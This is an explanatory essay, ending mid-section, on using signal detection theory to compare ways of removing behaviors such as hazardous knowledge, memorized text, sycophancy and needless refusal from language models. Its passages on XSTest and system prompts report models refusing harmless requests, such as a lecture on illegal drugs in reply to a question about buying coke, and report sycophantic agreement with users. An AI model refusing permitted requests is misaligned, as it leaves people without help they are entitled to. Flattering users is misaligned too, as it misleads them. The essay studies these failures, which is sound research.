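# Signal detection theory as a way to compare methods for removing behaviors from language models

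## What does it mean to remove a behavior from a language model, and what is lost with it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. It acquires its abilities by training on very large collections of text, but it can also acquire unwanted knowledge and behaviors, such as knowledge useful for building weapons or a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Training a new model without the offending data would often be the cleanest remedy, but it is too expensive to repeat for every unwanted behavior, so researchers have developed cheaper removal methods. A removal method is any change to a model or its prompt that aims to suppress a target behavior or body of knowledge.

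Methods for removing a behavior from a language model usually damage something the model should keep. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. Most also work at many settings, so a single method can give a cautious result or a drastic one. The trade-offs and the range of settings make it hard to say which method is better. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how observers tell a signal from background noise, may help because it separates an observer's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the observer's readiness to respond.

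### What developers want to remove

One target is hazardous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to remove knowledge that is a precursor, neighbor or component of what an attacker would need, such as laboratory protocols for reconstructing viruses. They aimed to keep general biology and computer security. The line is not sharp because, as they point out, much of cybersecurity serves defense as well as attack, so removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

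Another behavior that developers may want to remove is reciting memorized text. Models can reproduce private or copyrighted passages from their training data, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company delete data about them. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) write in *MUSE* that the altered model should ideally behave as if it had never seen the text.

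Sycophancy is a habit rather than a body of knowledge. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) studies factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a claim because the user appears to believe it, though it would otherwise reject the claim. Needless refusal is also a habit, and often a by-product of safety training. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Llama 2 model that answered "Where can I buy a can of coke?" with a lecture about illegal drugs.

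### The families of removal method

The simplest kind of unlearning, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each next token of the training text more probable, whereas gradient ascent adjusts them to make the next tokens of the unwanted text less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that gradient ascent alone soon reduces the model's general usefulness to zero and turns its answers into gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse. This happens because the quantity that gradient ascent maximizes has no upper limit, and each step can move the model about as far as the one before, even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted text.

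Regularized variants add terms that limit the damage to the rest of the model. A retain loss rewards correct prediction on text that the model should keep, and a KL term penalizes any departure from the original model's output probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' method, NPO, changes the forgetting term so that the push against a passage fades once the model gives it a much lower probability than the original model did. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a later survey, covers findings up to mid-2026 that challenge the central place of gradient ascent in unlearning.

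Other unlearning methods disrupt the model's internal representations, the intermediate vectors (activations) that it computes for each token. RMU, which Li and colleagues developed alongside their benchmark, pushes these vectors toward one fixed random vector when the text is hazardous and keeps them close to their original values when it is harmless. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) proposes a weaker condition. Its method, PINT, makes the vectors statistically independent of the next token in the unwanted text, so they may still differ from one another but no longer help to predict that token.

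Pruning deletes parts of the network. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to remove the ability to write computer code. They scored each neuron by its average activity on code divided by its average activity on general text, then switched off the highest-scoring neurons, 2% at a time.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model runs. In the common recipe, contrastive activation addition, the researcher collects pairs of answers that do and do not show a behavior and averages the difference between their activations. The result is a vector *v* that points toward the behavior. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes the intervention as

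*x′* = *x* + *αv*

where *x* is the activation at one layer of the network and *α* is a coefficient. A negative *α* pushes the model away from the behavior.

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on examples of the responses the developer wants, such as "I don't know" in reply to questions about a private person. This teaches the model a new response but may leave the old knowledge in place. Shkabrii and colleagues note that later fine-tuning on ordinary data can undo such refusals. Fine-tuning can also create new problems. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning on human ratings can induce sycophancy.

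A system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of every conversation. It requires the fewest resources of any method, but it too has side effects. Röttger and colleagues gave a small Mistral model a "guardrail" prompt. Unsafe answers became rarer, but the share of safe questions that the model refused in whole or in part rose from 1.6% to 18.8%. When they removed Llama 2's standard system prompt, such refusals fell from 59.6% to 29.6%. Both models date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the comparison shows how much a few sentences of instruction can change how often a model gives unsafe answers and how often it refuses safe questions.

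### Strength and collateral loss

The strength of a removal method is the setting that makes it act more or less. In steering it is the coefficient *α*, in pruning the share of neurons switched off, and in fine-tuning it may be the learning rate. PINT minimizes the sum

*λ* × (forgetting loss) + (retain loss)

and *λ* is its strength. At *λ* = 0 the model stays as it was. Shkabrii and colleagues print sample answers at three higher values, from a model that had to forget some invented authors. To a question about one author's gender identity, the model gave the forgotten answer word for word at the weak setting, a different and rather muddled answer at the moderate one, and an empty reply at the strong one. A system prompt has no such dial, though a developer can word it more or less strictly.

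The strength settings of these methods have no common unit. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered two models away from sycophancy and tried coefficients ten times larger on Gemma 2 27B than on Qwen 3 32B, because Qwen's activations are smaller at the layer they chose. If a coefficient does not carry over between two models, it certainly does not carry over from steering to pruning. To compare two methods fairly, one has to look at their effects rather than set both to "the same strength".

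Measuring the effects takes two sets of test prompts. The behavior should disappear on target prompts, while the model should perform as before on ordinary prompts, which the unlearning literature often calls the retain set. Suppression is the fall in the behavior on target prompts, and collateral loss is any fall in performance that the method causes on ordinary prompts. Which prompts belong in which set depends on the developer's aim. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) is a target prompt if the developer wants to remove needless refusal, but an ordinary prompt if the developer wants the model to stop assisting violence.

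Stronger suppression of a behavior tends to cause more collateral loss. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, enough to cut its accuracy on code by about 35%, its accuracy on general text fell by 5%. When they cut code accuracy by about 80%, general accuracy fell by 20%. Beyond some strength, the intervention breaks the model. One of the steering vectors that Kelkar and colleagues tested, at a coefficient of 500, reduced Qwen to repeating "the truth that is the truth". The model stopped flattering users only because it no longer gave coherent answers.

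One response is to fix the acceptable loss of ability in advance. For seven behaviors and four models, Raj looked for the steering coefficient that changed the behavior most while scores on three tests of general ability fell by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and then checked the chosen settings on new questions. Only 37.5% of the settings chosen under the 1-point limit still met the requirements for both behavior and ability, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. The 1-point figure is low partly because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to stay within the limit, and with one to two thousand questions per test, chance alone can push it over. Still, a steering setting that causes almost no loss of ability on the data used to choose it often causes more on new data.

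How much loss a researcher finds also depends on which ordinary prompts they test. Shapira and colleagues pruned a tiny set of weights that supports sycophancy, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. But the pruned models had also become less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. System prompts against sycophancy had the same side effect on four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. The more such a prompt reduced a model's deference to the user, the more it also reduced deference to an expert, a textbook or a tool, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two drops.

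Ordinary prompts close to the target are especially useful for showing what else a method removes. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a small model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping the majors. RMU and PINT both reduced accuracy on those occupations to near chance, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU and to 97% with PINT. A test of general knowledge would probably have missed most of that difference.

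Broad tests do catch some failures. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three ways of steering Llama-3.3-70B. One method lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge exam by about 16 points when the goal was honesty and by 4 when it was compassion, while another changed the score by no more than about 3 points throughout. The large drop occurred because neutral text fell on the side of the method's boundary that triggers correction, so the method steered harmless inputs too.

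### The standard tests

Five sets of questions recur throughout the literature on removal.

- WMDP, from Li and colleagues, consists of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Its questions are target prompts, and complete removal means a score no better than guessing.
- TOFU, which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, introduced, has 20 question-answer pairs on each of 200 fictitious authors. The model learns all of them and must then forget a few authors and keep the rest.
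- MUSE tests the removal of BBC news articles and Harry Potter books on six criteria, from word-for-word recall to general usefulness. Lee and colleagues ran eight unlearning methods through it and found that they often degraded the model's usefulness.
- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects and the usual source of ordinary prompts.
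- XSTest, from Röttger and colleagues, pairs 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous with 200 unsafe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the idea with 580 new prompts and a set of longer conversations.

### One model, one setting

The largest model Shkabrii and colleagues tested PINT on was LLAMA-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and measured the result on WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The original model answered 53.0% of the questions correctly. After unlearning, it averaged 27.6% over three runs, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy on MMLU went from 75.2% to 75.0%.

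The model answered about 1,053 of the 1,987 questions correctly before unlearning and about 548 after. Random guessing would get 497 right on average, so the model lost about nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing. Its MMLU score fell by 0.2 points, which is no larger than the reported variation between runs. The result is impressive as a demonstration that unlearning can work on a model of this size.

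But it is a single operating point, the pair of suppression and collateral loss that a method reaches at one strength. We can't tell from it how steeply the loss would climb if a developer raised *λ* to remove the last 2.6 points, or whether a lower *λ* would have done nearly as well. No rival method was run on the same 70B model, although six were run on the smaller ones. MMLU is also an average over 57 subjects. If the subjects counted equally, a fall of 11 points in one of them would lower the overall score by only 0.2.

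Suppose another method lowered LLAMA-3-70B's score on WMDP-Cyber to 35% without lowering its score on MMLU. It might be more precise than PINT, or it might be less precise but applied more weakly. The pruning results of Pochinkov and Schoots show how easy it would be to confuse the two. If 35% forgetting with a 5% loss were reported under one name, and 80% forgetting with a 20% loss under another, readers would think the first method was careful and the second thorough, but both results come from the same method stopped at different points. A comparison of two methods therefore has to separate how good each is at removal from how strongly it was applied.

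## How are removal methods compared now, and why do the rankings disagree?

Researchers have no agreed way to compare removal methods. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Unlearning Comparator*, a paper on image classifiers, that developers of unlearning methods used different measures and relied on aggregate scores and ad hoc tests. Research on language models is similarly inconsistent, with results reported in tables, scatter plots, combined scores, radar charts and curves. Each format involves choices that can change which method ranks first.

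### Tables with one checkpoint per method

The simplest comparison is a table with one row per method. A removal method produces a different altered model, or checkpoint, at each setting, so the researcher picks one checkpoint to represent it. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) made such a table of eight unlearning methods on TOFU, the test with fictitious authors. They gave each method 27 tuning trials on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, varying settings that affect strength, such as the learning rate and the weight of the retain loss. For each method, they kept the checkpoint with the best combination of forgetting and utility.

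They then graded the chosen checkpoints on ten metrics in three groups. Four metrics measure forgetting, for example by how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. Four measure privacy through membership inference attacks, which use a model's output to infer whether a text was in its training data. A method does best on privacy if its model behaves like a "retain model", one that was never trained on the forgotten authors, so forgetting either too much or too little can lower its score. The remaining two measure utility, through performance on other questions and the fluency of answers to questions about the forgotten authors.

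Dorna and colleagues ranked the same checkpoints twice, with and without privacy. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined, with privacy | Combined, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
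| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff, which is gradient ascent with a retain loss, moves from last place to first when privacy drops out of the score. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, moves from first to sixth. (Of the other newcomers, AltPO teaches the model plausible alternative facts, the two Idk methods teach it to say "I don't know", and UNDIAL lowers its confidence in the original answer.)

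Dorna and colleagues also state that the rule for choosing a checkpoint can change the ranking considerably. They did not publish a ranking under another rule, but their procedure suggests how this could happen. They left privacy out of the choice because measuring it requires a retain model, which developers don't normally have. Their rule therefore favored heavy forgetting, which the final score then penalized because it included privacy. A GradDiff checkpoint that had forgotten less might have scored much better on privacy, but it would not have been chosen under their rule.

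The ranking without privacy has a different problem. The retain model is the ideal outcome of unlearning on this test, yet it scores only 0.31 for forgetting, presumably because it can guess parts of the answers. With a utility of 0.99, its combined score without privacy works out at 0.47, which is lower than six of the eight methods. (The published table gives it 0.58, the figure from the ranking with privacy.)

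To check the metrics, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the knowledge in question and 30 without it. Three of the four privacy metrics separated the two groups very well. But all four did worse than the other eight metrics in a robustness test, in which the team compressed unlearned models or retrained them on the forgotten text. Whether GradDiff ranks first or last therefore depends on the metrics that are least robust to these changes.

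### Scatter plots

A scatter plot shows forgetting on one axis and utility on the other, with a dot for each method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses plots of this kind to compare steering methods, each at one chosen strength, with a separate plot for each ability that might suffer.

Such a plot shows when one method beats another on both forgetting and utility. In OpenUnlearning's figures, RMU scores lower on both than GradDiff, AltPO, IdkDPO and NPO. The ranking that includes privacy does not show this, and puts RMU second.

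When neither method is better on both measures, readers tend to favor the one whose dot is closest to the ideal corner, but which dot is closest can depend on how the researcher scaled the axes. With both axes running from 0 to 1, GradDiff is 0.21 from the corner and AltPO is 0.37. No method has a utility below 0.6, so a researcher might reasonably start the utility axis at 0.5 and stretch it to the same length. GradDiff is then 0.42 from the corner and AltPO is 0.38, so AltPO looks better.

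### The best suppression within a limit

Another approach is to fix the largest acceptable loss and look for the strongest suppression within it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) score sparse autoencoders this way in *SAEBench*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally with one feature per concept. Karvonen and colleagues look for features that are active more often on biology text from WMDP than on Wikipedia text, and force them to negative values whenever they activate. The autoencoder scores well if accuracy on WMDP's biology questions falls a lot while the loss of accuracy on MMLU stays within the limit.

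The choice of limit can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A lowers WMDP accuracy by 10 points when it loses 1 point on MMLU, and by 30 points when it loses 3. Method B lowers WMDP accuracy by 15 and 20 points for the same MMLU losses. B wins if the limit is 1 point, and A wins if it is 3. Losses within the limit don't count, so a method that loses 0.9 points on MMLU can tie with one that loses none. The number of settings tried can also affect the ranking, since the best of fifty will usually beat the best of five. And as Raj found with steering, a setting that only just meets the limit may exceed it on new questions.

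Rankings on two other SAEBench tests also depend on strength. Both tests switch off the *N* features most closely tied to a concept and measure how cleanly the concept disappears, so *N* serves as the strength. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that neither test ranked autoencoders consistently at low and high *N*. At *N* = 500, scores on both tests even fell as the autoencoders were trained longer. Chanin did not audit the unlearning score, so it may be more stable than these two.

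### Combined scores

A combined score reduces several measurements to one number. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used one to compare ways of steering Gemma-2, a family of open-weight models from Google, toward 500 concepts. Another language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, and it is zero if any of them is zero.

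Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths of each steering method on every concept. They chose the strength with the best overall score on half of the test instructions and reported its score on the other half. Prompting averaged 0.894, the best fine-tuning method averaged 0.741, and the best steering method, their own ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 0.239.

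The formula both ranks the methods and determines how strongly each one is applied. If fluency counted for less, the procedure would probably select higher strengths, and a method that produces awkward text but expresses the concept well could rank higher.

The type of average matters as well. For a forgetting score *f* and a utility score *u*, the arithmetic mean is (*f* + *u*)/2 and the harmonic mean is 2*fu*/(*f* + *u*). Here are two invented methods:

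| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A's complete forgetting makes up for its poor utility under the arithmetic mean, but the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower score, so B ranks higher.

The choice of average also changes the ranking with real data. Dorna and colleagues used harmonic means. If we take arithmetic means of their three scores instead, SimNPO stays first with 0.65, but GradDiff rises from last to second with 0.59, despite a privacy score of almost zero. The harmonic mean is the better choice if failure on one score makes a model unusable, but it can hide large differences between methods. For example, AltPO, NPO and IdkNLL all score 0.15 with privacy included, although their forgetting scores are 0.63, 0.52 and 0.08.

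### Radar charts

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares six unlearning methods using radar charts, which plot each measure on its own axis from a common center and join a method's scores into a polygon. The three axes show forgetting, resistance to attempts to recover the knowledge, and reasoning performance relative to the original model. On Llama-3.1-8B, with questions about facts from Wikidata, a method called PALU scored 93.0% for forgetting and 87.1% for resistance, but the model kept only 49.9% of its reasoning performance. With RMU, the model kept 99.2%, but much of the target knowledge remained.

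Readers of a radar chart will naturally compare the areas of the polygons, which amounts to using another combined score. With three axes and scores *a*, *b* and *c*, the area is proportional to *ab* + *bc* + *ca*. A method that scores 1, 1 and 0 therefore has a smaller triangle than one that scores 0.6 on every axis (1 against 1.08), although the first method has the higher average. With four or more axes, the area also depends on the order in which the researcher arranges them.

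A chart can't be used to decide which questions should count toward forgetting. When Qian and colleagues put direct questions to Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent had removed 72.0% of the original accuracy and RMU had removed 22.0%. On questions that the model had to answer by ruling out alternatives, gradient ascent had removed 33.3% and RMU 81.3%. A developer who tested only one type of question would therefore choose the method that does worse on the other.

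### Curves over steering strengths

A curve shows how a method performs at many strengths, so the researcher doesn't have to pick one. Wu and colleagues plotted concept scores against instruction scores as they increased the steering strength. Instruction scores fell steadily for every method. At the earlier of the two layers they tested in each model, concept scores rose and then fell. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any given instruction score, which is stronger evidence in its favor than a lead at one chosen strength.

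Yang and colleagues extended this approach to many more side effects. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and included prompting and fine-tuning for comparison. Their curves plot concept expression, on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2, against a composite of eleven side effects:

- relevance to the instruction, and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and precise instruction-following
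- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and the refusal rate on harmless requests.

For each side effect *j*, they compute

*d<sub>j</sub>* = (score before steering − score after steering) / (range of the scale)

and reverse the sign where a lower score is better. The composite is the plain average of the eleven values. A composite of 0.10 means that the model got worse by an average of 10% of each scale.

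Side effects generally grew as concept expression increased. A-PSR, a steering method that learns to vary its strength from token to token, scored higher than prompting on AxBench's overall measure. At its chosen strength, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. But no activation-steering method achieved more concept expression than prompting on either model without a larger composite side effect, so none dominates prompting. Prompting doesn't dominate all of them either, because it has only one operating point and some steering methods can express a concept more strongly.

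The composite gives all eleven side effects the same weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When every combination of weights was equally likely, no competing setting beat prompting on both counts in 99.83% of draws for the smaller model and 99.92% for the larger. When the draws favored concentrating the weight on a few side effects, the figures fell to 88.61% and 92.07%. The result is therefore more robust for a developer with broad concerns than for one who cares about only one or two side effects.

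Equal weights don't give MMLU and fluency the same influence, because a model that starts at 70% on MMLU can lose only about 45 points before it is guessing, whereas fluency can fall to zero. The check with random weights also covers this difference in scale, since rescaling a measure has the same effect on the composite as changing its weight.

Averaging the side effects is harder to defend because gains on one measure cancel losses on another, and some weak interventions did improve MMLU scores. The ranking of the methods also depended on which side effect was measured. Refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other side effects. If two curves cross, neither method dominates, and the researcher needs another rule, such as comparing the areas under their frontiers.

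AxBench and Yang and colleagues' suite both test whether a method can add a concept, so prompting's advantage may not carry over to removal. Prompting can easily make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but it cannot delete hazardous knowledge from the model's weights.

### The case for simpler formats

Single scores and tables take much less computation than curves. A curve with 14 strengths needs 14 times as many test answers as a single point, and most unlearning methods need a new training run for each strength. Even Yang and colleagues ran their more computationally demanding tests on only 50 of the 500 concepts, and tested full fine-tuning on only 20. Karvonen and colleagues wanted all their tests of an autoencoder to finish within one to two hours, which helped them compare more than 200 autoencoders.

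The simpler formats can also match a developer's decision, since a developer usually releases a model at one setting and a table shows how a method performs at one setting. If a company will accept no more than a 1-point loss on MMLU, it has little reason to care which method would be better at 5 points, and can compare methods at equal retention. A harmonic mean is useful too, because it keeps a model that has "forgotten" everything by producing gibberish from ranking near the top. But a company with a different limit, or different priorities among the side effects, would have to run the comparison again.

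## How does signal detection theory separate sensitivity from criterion?

Signal detection theory describes how an observer decides between two possibilities when the evidence is uncertain. According to *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), the theory's modern form emerged in the early 1950s from statistics and psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. In a typical early experiment, a listener had to say whether a faint tone had sounded against background noise. Other fields kept the words "signal" and "noise" when they adopted the theory. In a test for a disease, for example, the signal cases are the patients who have it and the noise cases are the patients who don't.

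*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a problem much like the one with removal methods. Of two tests for the same mental disorder, one detects more of the people who have it but also wrongly flags more of the people who don't. That test may be better at recognizing the disorder, or it may just give a positive result on less evidence. A similar problem arose in radiology in the 1940s, when radiologists classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some were readier than others to call an image abnormal.

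### Evidence and a threshold

Wixted's main example is a memory test. A person studies 25 faces, then sees them again mixed with 25 new ones and judges whether each face is old or new. Every face produces some feeling of familiarity. Old faces feel more familiar on average, but some made little impression the first time, and some new faces happen to look familiar. The person therefore needs a threshold, which the task doesn't determine, and answers "old" whenever the familiarity exceeds it.

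Signal detection theory always involves a quantity that sums up the evidence in each case and a threshold on that quantity. The quantity's distributions for signal and noise cases overlap. Sometimes the quantity and the threshold are both visible, as when a psychologist diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in any child who scores 10 or more on a checklist. In the memory test, only the person taking it has access to the evidence, so a researcher has to infer the distributions and the threshold from the answers.

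There are four possible outcomes:

| | Observer responds "yes" | Observer responds "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Signal case | Hit | Miss |
| Noise case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of signal cases that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of noise cases that get one. The other two rates are 1 − H and 1 − FA, so they add no information.

Separating sensitivity from criterion requires both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (FA). Someone who answers "old" to all 25 studied faces may have an excellent memory, or may have no memory of them and answer "old" to everything. Only their answers to new faces can distinguish the two. Lowering the threshold for answering "old" raises both H and FA, and raising it lowers both. To increase H and reduce FA at the same time, an observer needs evidence that better separates studied faces from new ones.

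### Deriving *d′* and *c*

The standard version of the theory assumes that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. The scale of the evidence is arbitrary, so we can set the mean of the noise distribution to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The mean of the signal distribution then lies a distance *d′* (pronounced "d prime") above 0. This distance is the observer's sensitivity.

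Two functions connect the distances to the rates. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and z is its inverse, which turns a share back into a position. For example, Φ(1) is about 0.84, so z(0.84) is about 1. By symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.50) is 0.

Let the threshold be at *k*. The false-alarm rate is the share of the noise distribution above *k*, and the hit rate is the share of the signal distribution above *k*:

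FA = Φ(−*k*), so z(FA) = −*k*

H = Φ(*d′* − *k*), so z(H) = *d′* − *k*

Subtracting the first result from the second removes *k*:

*d′* = z(H) − z(FA)

Because the threshold cancels out, *d′* stays the same wherever the observer puts it, provided that the assumptions about the distributions hold.

The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two means, which is at *d′*/2. The two distributions cross there, so the evidence favors neither answer. Substituting the expressions above gives

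*c* = *k* − *d′*/2 = −[z(H) + z(FA)]/2

A negative *c* means that the observer says "yes" more readily than a neutral observer would, and a positive *c* means the opposite. Landy's handbook chapter, also titled *Signal Detection Theory*, measures the criterion from the mean of the noise distribution instead of the neutral point, so its values of *c* are larger by *d′*/2.

Wixted compares two people who took the memory test. The first had H = 0.84 and FA = 0.16, and the second had H = 0.98 and FA = 0.50. Their *d′* is the same, about 2.0, and they differ only in *c*, which is 0 for the first person and about −1 for the second. Averaging their accuracy on old and new faces gives 84% for the first person and 74% for the second, which wrongly suggests that the first has the better memory.

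### The ROC curve

Rearranging the formula for *d′* gives the hit rate for any false-alarm rate:

H = Φ(z(FA) + *d′*)

With *d′* fixed, this equation describes a curve from the point where the observer never says "yes" (H = 0, FA = 0) to the one where the observer always does (H = 1, FA = 1). This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox devised in 1954. When *d′* = 0, the curve is the diagonal H = FA. As *d′* increases, the curve bends toward the top left corner, where the observer says "yes" to every signal case and to no noise case. Sensitivity determines which curve an observer is on, and the criterion determines the observer's position along it.

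To trace a curve, an experimenter has to make the observer move the threshold without changing the evidence. Instructions can do this ("only say 'new' if you are sure"), and so can payoffs that penalize misses or false alarms more heavily. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on jury decisions in which the definition of reasonable doubt in the jurors' instructions changed how willing they were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

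Changing the base rate, the share of cases that are signals, also moves the threshold. An observer who wants as many correct answers as possible should say "yes" whenever a signal is more probable than not, given the evidence. Landy's derivation of the best threshold, rewritten for a criterion measured from the midpoint, comes to

*c* = ln(share of noise cases / share of signal cases) / *d′*

For an observer with a *d′* of 2, the best criterion is 0 when half the cases are signals, which gives a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. If only a tenth of the cases are signals, the best criterion is 1.10, and the rates fall to 46% and 1.8%. In experiments, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Their results still trace the same curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate, because every criterion gives a point on it.

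Confidence ratings are more economical because they give several points from one round of testing. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the ratings of one reader who examined brain scans from 109 patients on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of these patients, 51 had a disease and 58 did not. We can first count only a rating of 5 as a "yes", then 4 and 5, and so on:

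| Ratings counted as "yes" | H | FA | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33/51 = 0.65 | 2/58 = 0.03 | 2.20 |
| 4 and 5 | 44/51 = 0.86 | 13/58 = 0.22 | 1.85 |
| 3 to 5 | 46/51 = 0.90 | 19/58 = 0.33 | 1.74 |
| 2 to 5 | 48/51 = 0.94 | 25/58 = 0.43 | 1.74 |

Five ratings give four points on the curve, because counting every rating as a "yes" would only give its end point.

### The area under the curve

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole curve in one number. It is 0.5 for an observer who can't tell signal from noise and 1 for a perfect observer. It also equals the chance that the observer ranks a randomly chosen signal case above a randomly chosen noise case.

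We can see why by lowering the threshold past one case at a time, starting with the case that has the strongest evidence. Each signal case it passes raises the hit rate and moves the curve up a small step, while each noise case moves the curve a small step to the right. We can then cut the area under the curve into thin horizontal strips, one for each upward step. Each strip runs from the curve to the right-hand edge of the graph, so its length is 1 − FA, the share of noise cases the threshold has not yet passed. These noise cases all rank below the signal case that produced the step. Adding up the areas of the strips therefore gives the average share of noise cases that a signal case outranks, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen signal case outranks a randomly chosen noise case.

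This argument uses only the order of the cases, so the distributions can have any shape and don't need to be equally wide. Hanley and McNeil point out that the Wilcoxon test, a standard statistical test based on ranks, also estimates this area.

In the brain scan data, there are 51 × 58 = 2,958 ways to pair a diseased patient with a normal one. The diseased patient had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, and the two had the same rating in 310. Counting each tie as half gives (2,487 + 155) / 2,958 = 0.893. Joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines gives the same area. A smooth curve based on normal distributions gives a slightly larger area, 0.911, because straight lines between a few points miss some of the area under a bowed curve.

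If the two distributions are normal and equally wide, we can calculate the area from *d′* alone. The difference between a random signal value and a random noise value has a mean of *d′* and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The chance that this difference is above zero is

AUC = Φ(*d′*/√2)

In a forced-choice test, the observer sees one signal case and one noise case together and has to pick the signal, without setting a threshold. An unbiased observer's expected share of correct choices equals the AUC.

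### Three removal methods

Suppose that a removal method works like an observer. Target prompts are the signal cases, ordinary prompts are the noise cases, and the method says "yes" by suppressing the model's usual response. Here are three invented methods:

| Method | H | FA | *d′* | *c* | AUC | H/FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 | 0.90 | 3 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | +0.38 | 0.90 | 7 |
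| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 | 0.96 | 9 |

For method A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so the difference, *d′*, is 1.81 (calculated before rounding). For method B, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives the same *d′*. According to the theory, A and B are equally good at telling target prompts from ordinary ones, but B is applied more cautiously. If a developer lowered B's threshold far enough, B would suppress 90% of target behavior and damage 30% of ordinary responses, as A does.

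The ratio H/FA leads to a different conclusion. Given equal numbers of prompts, B suppresses seven target responses for every ordinary response it breaks, and A only three, so B looks more than twice as precise. But the ratio varies along a single curve of constant *d′*. At a *d′* of 1.81, a false-alarm rate of 1% goes with a hit rate of 30%, a ratio of 30. A developer could improve the ratio of any method on this curve by applying it more weakly, even though it would then leave most of the unwanted behavior in place.

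Method C is better than both A and B. It suppresses as many target responses as A while breaking a third as many ordinary ones, and it suppresses more target responses than B without breaking more ordinary ones. The three operating points are enough to show this, but concluding that A and B are equal requires signal detection theory, because neither is better on both rates.

### Rates of 0 and 1

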